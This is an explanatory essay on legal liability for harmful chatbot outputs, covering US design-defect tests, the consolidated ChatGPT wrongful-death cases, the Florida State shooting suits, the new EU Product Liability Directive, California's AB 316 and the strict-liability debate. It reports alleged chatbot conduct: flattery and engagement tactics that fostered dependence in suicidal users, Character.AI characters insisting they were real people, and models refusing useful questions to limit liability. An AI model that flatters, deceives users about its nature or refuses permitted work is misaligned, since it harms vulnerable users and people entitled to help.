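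The states where most of the chatbot cases are pending treat the tests differently. In California a plaintiff can use either. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who relies on risk and utility only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. But after *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California courts apply the consumer test only where people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Florida's highest court kept the consumer test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and doesn't require proof of an alternative design, though many other states do.

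The choice of test matters a great deal for harm that nobody knows how to prevent. The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula for negligence, so a company that has adopted every worthwhile safeguard will usually pass it. Liability under this test is called strict but works mostly like negligence. But a company can fail the consumer expectations test even if no better design was available.

National Law Review points out that plaintiffs who propose an alternative design for a language model may struggle to connect an output to any piece of programming, since developers can't fully explain a model's choice of words. This obstacle is smaller than it seems, because an expert can test a chatbot with and without the proposed safeguard. A plaintiff can similarly show that one tyre bursts less often than another by testing both, without explaining the behaviour of every molecule of rubber.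 It is harder to show that the safer chatbot remains useful, because a stricter setting also stops harmless answers.

### A conversation that shows signs of crisis

Plaintiffs could propose, as an alternative design, a chatbot that ends or redirects a conversation when the user seems to be at risk of suicide. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a month, and the user is at risk in 10,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly reacts to 0.5% of the others would interrupt 9,000 conversations with users at risk and about 50,000 with users who are not.

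How much harm those 50,000 mistakes do depends on what the chatbot does next. If it ends the conversation, it cuts off students writing about a poet's suicide and people grieving for a friend, as well as 9,000 people in crisis. If it drops any role play, asks whether the person is safe and gives them a helpline number, the student loses perhaps a minute. A plaintiff would therefore do better to propose the second response.

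The company might concede this and argue about the setting. Suppose a stricter detector catches 95% of the crisis conversations but wrongly reacts to 3% of the others. It reaches 500 more people in crisis and interrupts about 250,000 more people who aren't, or 500 for each extra person reached. If each interruption lasts a minute, those 500 take up a little over eight hours of other people's time, which a jury may think is a small burden. If the chatbot ended those 500 conversations instead, the jury might well decide the other way. The company's defence that a stricter detector causes more false alarms is therefore much weaker when the chatbot responds to them gently.

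The plaintiff also needs evidence that redirecting helps. OpenAI's published figures for sensitive conversations measure whether the answers met the company's written standards, but they don't show whether fewer people came to harm.

Features that companies have since introduced may help plaintiffs prove that a safer design was feasible. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes Trusted Contact, a feature OpenAI began to offer in May 2026. An adult user can name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers find signs of serious danger. In federal courts, Rule 407 stops plaintiffs from using such later improvements to prove negligence or a design defect. Plaintiffs can use them to prove that an improvement was feasible, but only if the company disputes it. In California, by contrast, plaintiffs can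 use later improvements as evidence in strict liability cases, as the state's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

Under the consumer expectations test, a plaintiff doesn't need these calculations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Few customers know how ChatGPT works, but most would probably expect it not to encourage a suicidal teenager. OpenAI could reply that, under *Soule*, a language model's design is too technical to judge from everyday experience. That reply is more convincing when the dispute is over how a detector was set than when it is over encouragement that anyone can recognise.

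The test is less helpful to someone who got a wrong dose from a chatbot, because chatbots carry notices that they make mistakes, and most regular users have seen one. This may change if errors become rare and people stop expecting them. A safer product could then more easily count as defective when it fails.

### A repeated design choice

Most of the plaintiffs in the largest group of cases don't complain about a rare accident. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI to be handled together, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines, whose case is one of the 12, opposed it. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

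In that request, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that made users psychologically dependent on it. They cite its memory of intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery that affirmed whatever users felt, persistent efforts to continue the conversation, and availability at any hour. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to stay engaged with users even when they were suicidal. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages in their son's conversations for self-harm, but that ChatGPT never ended a session. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

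If the plaintiffs' allegations are true, unpredictability is a much weaker defence. A provider can say that nobody chose a sentence that appears once in a million answers, but it can't easily say this about a tendency that runs through months of conversation and follows from features it built on purpose. The plaintiffs also don't have to argue that a single answer was defective, like one faulty bottle from a production line, because they object to something in every copy. They can more easily name an alternative design too, since a company can make a chatbot less flattering or limit its memory. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI restored a less flattering version in about a day.

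The defence still has good arguments. Hundreds of millions of people used the same features, and many liked them. A memory feature that worsens one person's dependence can save another from having to explain an illness again in every conversation. Lawsuits are drawn from the worst conversations, so they can't show how often a feature does harm. A jury that weighs risk against utility needs to know how many people were hurt and what everyone else would lose without the feature.

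The request combines the two kinds of complaint, that OpenAI made deliberate choices and that ChatGPT often fails to recognise acute distress and then produces "unpredictable, biased, or even harmful outputs". On this view, releasing a chatbot that reacts unpredictably to people in crisis is itself a design defect. This is probably the plaintiffs' best answer to a company that attributes a harmful output to chance, though they still have to identify a design that would have reacted more reliably.

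No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product. The San Francisco order dealt with how to manage the cases, and Murphy paused them until a coordinating judge was in place. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a related lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That decision concerned the overlap with the state cases. The campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases on October 16 and expects them to join the San Francisco proceedings.

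### The Florida State University shooting

Florida allows strict liability claims by bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures, so victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University don't need to have used ChatGPT to bring one. One plaintiff, the widow of a man who died, says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026.

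In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, "much less a defective one", and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued in a separate filing in one of the suits that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. No ruling on these arguments was publicly known by early December 2026.

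The argument about factual information is strong if ChatGPT only provided information available in a library. The case would then resemble the mushroom case, except that the person using the information was a criminal. The argument is weaker if the conversations contained enough signs of an attack for a well-designed safeguard to detect. OpenAI's point that it couldn't have known this man's plan doesn't fully answer a design claim, because a safeguard has to work for a whole class of conversations.

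But detecting an attacker is much harder than detecting a crisis. If one user in ten million is planning a shooting, a detector that wrongly flags one user in 10,000 will flag about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. They may be hunters, crime writers or frightened students. Refusing to answer one of their questions does little harm, but reporting them all to the police would do a lot. The plaintiffs will have to specify what ChatGPT should have done, and at which point in the conversations.

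### What caused the harm?

A defective design doesn't make the company liable unless it caused the injury. When the injury involves a false statement or a wrong dose, replaying the conversation on a safer version of the model can help prove that the defect caused it. In a case about suicide or a shooting, the replay can show that the chatbot would have written something else, but not what the person would have done after reading it.

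The chatbot doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. Courts commonly ask whether the defect was a substantial factor, and a jury could find that it was, even if the person was already ill. But American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's conduct. In *Garcia*, Conway agreed that a company without custody of a person ordinarily has no duty to prevent suicide. She let the negligence claim continue because the companies had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The Florida State University cases raise a similar problem because they involve a deliberate crime by another person.

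The company can also blame misuse. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributed their son's death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. It cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and everyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, the jury will have to weigh those responses against the ones his parents complain about.

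Terms of use are weaker evidence than the answers. A manufacturer has to design for foreseeable misuse, which is why a chair should hold someone who stands on it. OpenAI has itself estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it would struggle to argue that such conversations are unforeseeable. Misuse is a better defence against someone who worked hard to defeat the safeguards, at least if the method was new. Even then, it may only reduce the award. Since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California juries have reduced damages in strict liability cases by the plaintiff's share of the fault.

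### Warnings

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. The plaintiff has to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. In Florida, the claim fails if the plaintiff already knew the risk or never read the label, because a better label would have made no difference to someone who didn't read it. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The companies objected that she hadn't shown any habit of reading warnings or monitoring his use of technology. Conway found no authority that required her to show this at that stage.

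The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes warns users about wrong facts, but not that months of conversation might deepen a delusion or make a teenager dependent. The chatbot can also undermine a disclaimer by contradicting it. Garcia alleged that many characters on Character.AI insisted they were real people when users asked.

Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a company can't rely on a warning alone for a serious danger that it could reasonably have designed out. A notice may be enough when a model occasionally gets a date wrong, but it isn't a good substitute for a safer response to someone in crisis, who is unlikely to stop and consider it. Alerting another person may work better, but OpenAI's Trusted Contact is optional, so it can help only users who chose a contact before they needed help.

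## What have legislators said about autonomous and undiscoverable faults?

American judges are still working out whether a chatbot is a product, but EU legislators have already decided that it is. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must pay for injuries that defective software causes, even if they took every reasonable care. The directive applies to products that come onto the EU market after December 8, 2026. (The original text had December 9, and a correction in May 2026 changed the date.)

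Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. The old rules therefore still apply to a chatbot that launched in autumn 2026, at least until its provider substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the provider's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new danger or increases an existing one. A friendlier tone probably wouldn't qualify, but turning a general chatbot into one that recommends medicines might.

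### Which harms count

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but it doesn't list damage to reputation. Personal injury includes psychological harm if it amounts to a recognised medical condition. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a directive's aims, the European Union adds that purely economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination shouldn't create liability by themselves.

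So the accountant can't use the directive to recover the business he lost, but it doesn't affect his claims under national law. If the accusation had made him clinically depressed, he could try to claim for his treatment and the earnings he lost through the illness, but he would have to convince a court that a false accusation makes a chatbot unsafe.

People with physical injuries have a better case. Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot built on a model rented from an AI company. A customer asks how much of a painkiller she can take, and the chatbot's answer is ten times the safe dose. She takes that amount and ends up in hospital.

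The pharmacy counts as the chatbot's manufacturer because it offers the chatbot under its own name. If the model itself is defective, the AI company is also liable, as the maker of a component. The customer can claim the full amount from either company, and terms of use can't remove that right. The AI company is not liable if it proves that the fault was in the pharmacy's design, such as a system prompt that instructed the model to always name a dose. If the AI company is based outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is also liable.

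The directive treats software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, so neither company can defend itself by arguing that it only provides a service, as OpenAI argues in California. A free chatbot also counts as a product if a business supplies it commercially. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside any business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

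### Is a wrong dose only information?

The companies have a better argument in a recital that excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, because they could argue that the wrong dose is content too. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice considered a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her skin. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product.

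But a newspaper only carries text that somebody has written, whereas a chatbot's software computes the answer. According to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". If every output were mere information, the maker of an app that miscalculated an insulin dose would also escape liability, which would be a strange result for a directive that expressly covers AI systems. The customer therefore has the better argument, although the companies' argument is stronger if the chatbot accurately quoted a web page that was wrong.

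### Unexpected behaviour and defects

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires or the public has a right to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and whether it can keep learning after its release. Under one recital, a company that builds a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

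This recital comes closest to addressing unpredictable outputs, but a provider could argue that it covers only products that change in use, and that an ordinary chatbot doesn't "develop" anything because its weights stay fixed while people talk to it. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. The recital is also based on the expectation that software should prevent hazardous behaviour, and people can expect this of a fixed model as much as of a changing one.

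Even on the wider reading, the customer has to show a defect. If the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in a million answers, the court must decide whether the public can expect better, and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. A notice that chatbots make mistakes would help the companies less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters*, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But releasing a safer version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

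### Proving a defect from outside

The customer has a screenshot and her hospital records, while the companies have the test results, the logs and the complaints from other users. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose the relevant evidence they hold. It can make them compile this evidence in a form she can understand, but it must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If a company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.

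The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, as in the *Escola* case. A pharmacist would call a tenfold overdose an obvious malfunction too. The provider might reply that occasional errors are normal for a language model, but that would be a hard argument to make in court about a pharmacy's chatbot.

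Another presumption probably helps her more. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure because the technology is so complex, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. If the evidence makes a defect 70% likely, a court that normally requires a high degree of probability might reject the claim. The directive gives no percentage, but 70% should be enough for the presumption. The companies can then try to prove the opposite.

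In a statement for a parliamentary hearing, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry argues that the disclosure rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026, *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026*). It fears that competitors will use lawsuits to get at trade secrets. It also expects courts to hold failed tests against companies that didn't record what they changed afterwards.

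A company that withholds evidence can still win the case, because it can rebut the presumption and the customer must still prove her injury and its cause. The chamber therefore goes too far when it claims that such a company loses. The chamber's point about failed tests is fair, although a careful developer should record its response to them anyway. A less careful developer might be tempted not to test, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence that it has, as in American discovery.

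### The development risk defence

A manufacturer doesn't have to pay for a defect if it proves that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company knew.

People in the industry know that language models invent facts, but nobody foresaw this particular dose, so the defence depends on what "the defect" means. The AI company would say it was the specific flaw in the weights that produced a tenfold dose in reply to the customer's exact words. Nobody could have found that flaw, because nobody can try every prompt. The customer would say the defect was the model's tendency to invent doses, which was easy to discover.

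Courts disagreed in the same way over infected blood under the 1985 directive, which contains an almost identical defence. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for a donation infected with HIV, because no test at the time could have detected the virus in that donation. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donations carried the infection, and the judge held that the defence doesn't protect a producer who knows of a risk but can't tell which bags are affected.

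Germany's Federal Court of Justice takes a similar view to the English court. In 1995 it refused the defence to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded, because the danger was familiar even if nobody could have spotted the flaw in that bottle. In 2009 it considered a claim by a driver who said his side airbags had gone off as he drove over potholes. The court held that the defence depends on whether the general risk of the chosen design was discoverable, not on whether the specific fault that caused the injury was.

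If courts apply this view to language models, a provider can't use the defence for an ordinary hallucination. This is better than the AI company's reading, under which the defence would cover nearly every invented fact, even those the company had forecast, and the recital on unexpected behaviour would have little effect. But if courts defined the defect as the risk that a model might write anything, no provider could ever use the defence, which legislators chose to keep. As with foreseeability in negligence, courts need a description somewhere in between, such as "invents doses of medicines".

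The defence would then remain available for new kinds of failure. Emergent misalignment might have qualified before researchers reported it in early 2025, and they may yet discover another effect that surprises the whole field. The provider would have to prove that existing methods couldn't have revealed the failure. By the rule of three, a test of 300,000 answers would probably reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000. The defence would be much more plausible for a failure that occurs once in ten billion, because finding it would take 30 billion graded answers. The provider might still have been able to estimate that risk from a smaller test, using the forecasting methods of Jones, Angell and their colleagues.

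The date used to judge what was discoverable also matters, because a provider that runs its own chatbot can update it at any moment. Suppose a model comes out in January, researchers describe a new kind of failure in March, and the failure injures a user in June. The directive refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A provider might argue that the "or" lets it rely on what people knew in January, but the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), uses the moment when the product leaves the manufacturer's control, so the March research would count against a provider that still runs the chatbot in June.

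A provider may also argue that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, so the public can't expect perfect answers. That might persuade a court that there was no defect, but the provider would then find it harder to claim that nobody could have discovered one.

### Different laws in different countries

Member states can exclude the defence. A state that already does so may continue if it notifies the European Commission by December 9, 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion has to limit it to specific kinds of product and show that it is proportionate and serves the public interest. For example, a government could try to exclude the defence for medical chatbots.

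Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, and Hungary limits it for medicines, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A patient injured by a failure that nobody could have discovered could therefore win compensation in Helsinki but not in Berlin.

Many states are late. When Reed Smith reviewed their progress less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law in October, to take effect on December 9. In Austria, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

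The delay matters to injured people because a directive doesn't directly bind private companies. Until a state passes its own law, its courts can interpret existing law in line with the directive only as far as that law's wording allows. An injured person who loses out may be able to sue the state for missing the deadline, but that is a slower and less certain way to get compensation.

### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act

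The Commission had also planned to help people like the accountant, whose losses fall outside product liability. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts would, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The proposal also provided for disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The accountant would still have had to prove carelessness, but he might not have had to show exactly how it led to the false sentence.

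The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. On October 22, 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and said people would hold the charger's manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

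Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. The new Product Liability Directive already covers the AI equivalent of an exploding charger, so van Sparrentak's comparison doesn't show why the EU needs another law. The case for another law is stronger when the harm is lost business, a damaged reputation or discrimination, which the directive doesn't cover. The AI Act regulates what companies must do but gives injured people no right to compensation. The accountant could complain to the authority that enforces the Act, and the authority could fine a company that had broken it, but he wouldn't receive the money.

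The Act can still help someone with a physical injury. If a provider breaks one of the Act's mandatory safety requirements, and that requirement exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective. A missing log can lead to the same presumption if the law requires the provider to keep it. But the Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which usually don't include ordinary customer service chatbots. Legislators have also since postponed a core part of the Act.

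### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) addresses autonomy more directly. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in California courts that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada made roughly this argument when it denied responsibility for its chatbot's answer, and the Canadian tribunal rejected it without any special statute. An American court might well have done the same, so the new rule may change few results, but it saves plaintiffs from having to argue the point.

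AB 316 doesn't itself make anyone liable, because the plaintiff must still prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. The statute preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant show that someone else was partly at fault. Amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025).

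In the accountant's case, the AI company couldn't deny responsibility by saying that the model made up the conviction by itself. It could still argue that a reasonable company wouldn't have foreseen this kind of accusation, blame the directory for a system prompt that encouraged speculation, or produce evidence that the shop owner had already decided to hire someone else. It could use the model's unpredictability to support any of these arguments. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which is fair, because the ban stops defendants from treating the model as an independent wrongdoer but still lets them use its randomness as evidence that they acted reasonably.

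### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further than AB 316. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that it was defective. States could still give people stronger protection. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

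Other proposals could weaken state laws such as AB 316. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part because the wording wasn't precise enough.

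### The British view that existing law is enough

The UK has no special statute on liability for AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on the subject on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court (2026), the chambers of one of the statement's authors. The statement covers unintended harm and concludes that the law of England and Wales can largely deal with it without special rules for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

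The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this was meant to capture an unpredictable relationship between input and output, reasoning people can't inspect, and users' limited control over the result. The taskforce thus treated unpredictability as an ordinary feature of AI, but not as a reason to replace the law of negligence, contract or defamation.

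The statement isn't legally binding, as Stevens &amp; Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, but it may influence judges. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the High Court adopted the taskforce's earlier analysis of whether bitcoin is property. Courts will also have to decide many details themselves, because general principles don't specify how many false answers a careful provider may allow.

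England, Wales and Scotland still apply the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to product claims. The Act is based on the old EU directive and doesn't mention software. Northern Ireland must adopt the new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast may therefore have a clear product claim over a chatbot that recommended the wrong dose, while a patient in Liverpool would first have to argue that the chatbot is a product.

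The accountant might do better in England than in most American states. The taskforce's statement covers defamation, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB. In English law, he would have to show serious harm to his reputation and persuade the court that the directory or the AI company had published the accusation. He wouldn't normally have to prove that either was careless, and a company that claimed the accusation was true would have to prove it.

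## Should providers pay for harm that reasonable care could not prevent?

In the Hand formula example, a provider with every worthwhile safeguard still causes 12 serious harms a year. The 12 injured people lose an average of $1 million each and can't recover it through a negligence claim. Under strict liability, the provider would pay the $12 million. If it had ten million paying customers, it could cover that cost by charging each of them $1.20 more a year.

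This is a good reason to compensate them, but health insurance or a public fund could also spread the loss. A better argument for making the provider pay is that doing so might prevent some of the harm.

### How strict liability could prevent harm

Much of this argument comes from Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two rules by how well they encourage people to reduce accidents. His *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) concludes that strict liability tends to do this better.

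Strict liability wouldn't make the provider in the example buy the stricter safeguard, which costs $10 million and prevents $5 million of harm, because paying the damages is cheaper. It differs from negligence in its effect on precautions that a court can't easily check. Shavell's example is a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane, because an injured person would struggle to prove that the firm needed a newer one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any crane accident, so it has a reason to replace the crane even if no one could prove that it should have.

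For a language model, the precaution might be research. Suppose a $3 million project would find a way to prevent four of the 12 harms. A provider that already takes reasonable care has no legal reason to fund the project, since no court would call it careless for failing to invent something. Under strict liability, the project would save the provider $4 million in damages. This incentive to fund research matters more for chatbots than for cranes, because nobody yet knows how to eliminate hallucination.

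Weil, a law professor, makes a similar argument about advanced AI in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He thinks developers should pay for harm even if they followed best practice, because safety is an unsolved technical problem and best practice may not be good enough. He concedes that they would still spend too little on safety research, since competitors benefit from the results without paying for them.

Strict liability also affects how much risky activity a company takes on. Weil points out that when a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether she was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask how a provider tested its chatbot, but probably not whether it should have offered the chatbot. Suppose four of the 12 harms come from a medical advice feature that earns $3 million a year. Under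 a negligence rule, a careful provider would keep the feature. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million a year on the feature and probably close it.

Whether that is a good result depends on how much the feature's users benefit. If they get $5 million of benefit beyond what they pay, closing the feature sacrifices $8 million of benefit to avoid $4 million of harm. Weil would reply that customers who benefit that much will pay a higher price, so the provider can afford the damages. This is plausible for a business that buys tax software, but less convincing for a free chatbot, or when the benefit goes to someone other than the customer, such as a child whose father recognises meningitis from an answer.

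### Dynamite, tigers and chatbots

American courts already apply strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Courts interpret "common" broadly. A single company's gas pipelines can count as common if they run all over town, so a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would almost certainly count too.

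Shavell wants courts to drop the rule that strict liability applies only to uncommon activities, because an activity is no less dangerous when it is common. He found no other country that limits strict liability this way. He traces the rule to the advisers who drafted the first *Restatement* in 1938, and they appear to have invented it.

Even without that requirement, an ordinary chatbot might not be dangerous enough to justify strict liability. Shavell himself says that strict liability has little benefit where careful conduct leaves little danger. Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, but he is mainly worried about disasters such as attacks on power grids. His comparison supports strict liability much better for systems that could cause serious physical harm than for a chatbot that gets a criminal record wrong. American courts also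 have less freedom to impose strict liability for false accusations, because the First Amendment has required some fault since *Gertz*, at least on matters of public concern.

### Useful answers that might disappear

The main argument for requiring fault is that a provider pays for the harm its answers cause but earns nothing for the harm they prevent. Suppose the medical feature seriously injures four people a year and saves 30 from serious injury. A provider that has to pay for the four injuries may close the feature, although it does far more good than harm. Or it may train the model to refuse questions about medicines, which costs little and protects the company. Negligence law creates a weaker version of the same temptation, because a careful provider doesn't have to pay.

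American vaccine makers faced this problem in the 1980s, when parents sued over brain injuries that they blamed on the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Liability can therefore drive a useful product off the market. But later research found little evidence that the vaccine had caused these injuries, so the manufacturers' problem was partly that they might have to pay for harm they hadn't caused. AI companies could face the same problem in cases about suicide or psychosis, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm.

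Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, think companies may be unable to run AI lawyers and doctors profitably if they are liable for what these say. They accept that some services may disappear as a result, writing, "We're OK with this outcome." They note that a human doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. But malpractice requires carelessness, so the comparison supports holding AI doctors to the same standard as human ones, not a stricter one.

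Strict liability also works badly against a company that can't pay. If a small developer has $5 million and owes $12 million, the injured people go without $7 million of their compensation, and the developer has no financial reason to prevent harm that would cost more than its assets. Larger competitors would pay in full. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion judgment, but is less confident about start-ups, whose assets are mostly software and staff.

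Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can't update copies on other people's computers, and free downloads bring in no revenue to cover damages. If they had to pay for all the harm strangers caused with those copies, many would probably stop publishing their models. Hilbert would reduce the original developer's share of liability when someone downstream removes the safeguards. This is a sensible limit, because the person who removed them was better placed to prevent the harm.

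Users can also prevent some harm, such as by checking a dose before taking it. Strict liability needn't protect users who don't, since Shavell assumes that a victim's own carelessness would still count against them. The accountant had no chance to prevent his harm, and he can't punish the provider by switching to a competitor, as a customer can. Trout argues that the risk of losing customers already gives companies a reason to protect them, so liability matters more when the victim is an outsider. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for the accountant than for a user, at least in terms of incentives.

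If the AI company had to pay for everything, however, the directory would have little reason to write a careful system prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where several parties can reduce a harm, each must face some liability, or it will spend too little on prevention. A rule that made both companies liable to the accountant and let a court divide the damages between them would avoid this problem.

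### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law treat AI programs like agents who act for a person or company but have no intentions of their own. Where liability normally depends on what someone knew or intended, courts would presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or judge the people behind it by an objective standard such as reasonable care. A company couldn't escape liability by arguing that its model lacked intent.

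Ayres and Balkin argue that the law sometimes makes liability depend on a person's actual state of mind in order to protect human freedom. Someone who fears punishment for an honest mistake may also keep quiet about things that are true. A language model doesn't fear punishment, but the company that trains it may, and the company can respond by making the model refuse more questions, including ones with useful answers.

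They also say that a company shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. But for false accusations they recommend treating the model like a product, so that its designers are liable only if they designed or trained it carelessly. The two ideas conflict. If the directory employed a receptionist who carelessly confused the accountant with a convicted fraudster, it would ordinarily be liable for her mistake, however well it had trained her. If its chatbot made the same mistake, no one would be liable if the model had been designed and trained carefully, so replacing the receptionist would have lowered the directory's duty of care.

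A court could avoid this by asking whether a careful person doing the same job would have given the answer. The model's unpredictability would then not excuse the company, just as an employee's bad day does not excuse an employer. If a careful person would have avoided nine of the 12 harmful answers, the company would pay $9 million for those nine, even if nobody could have trained the model better.

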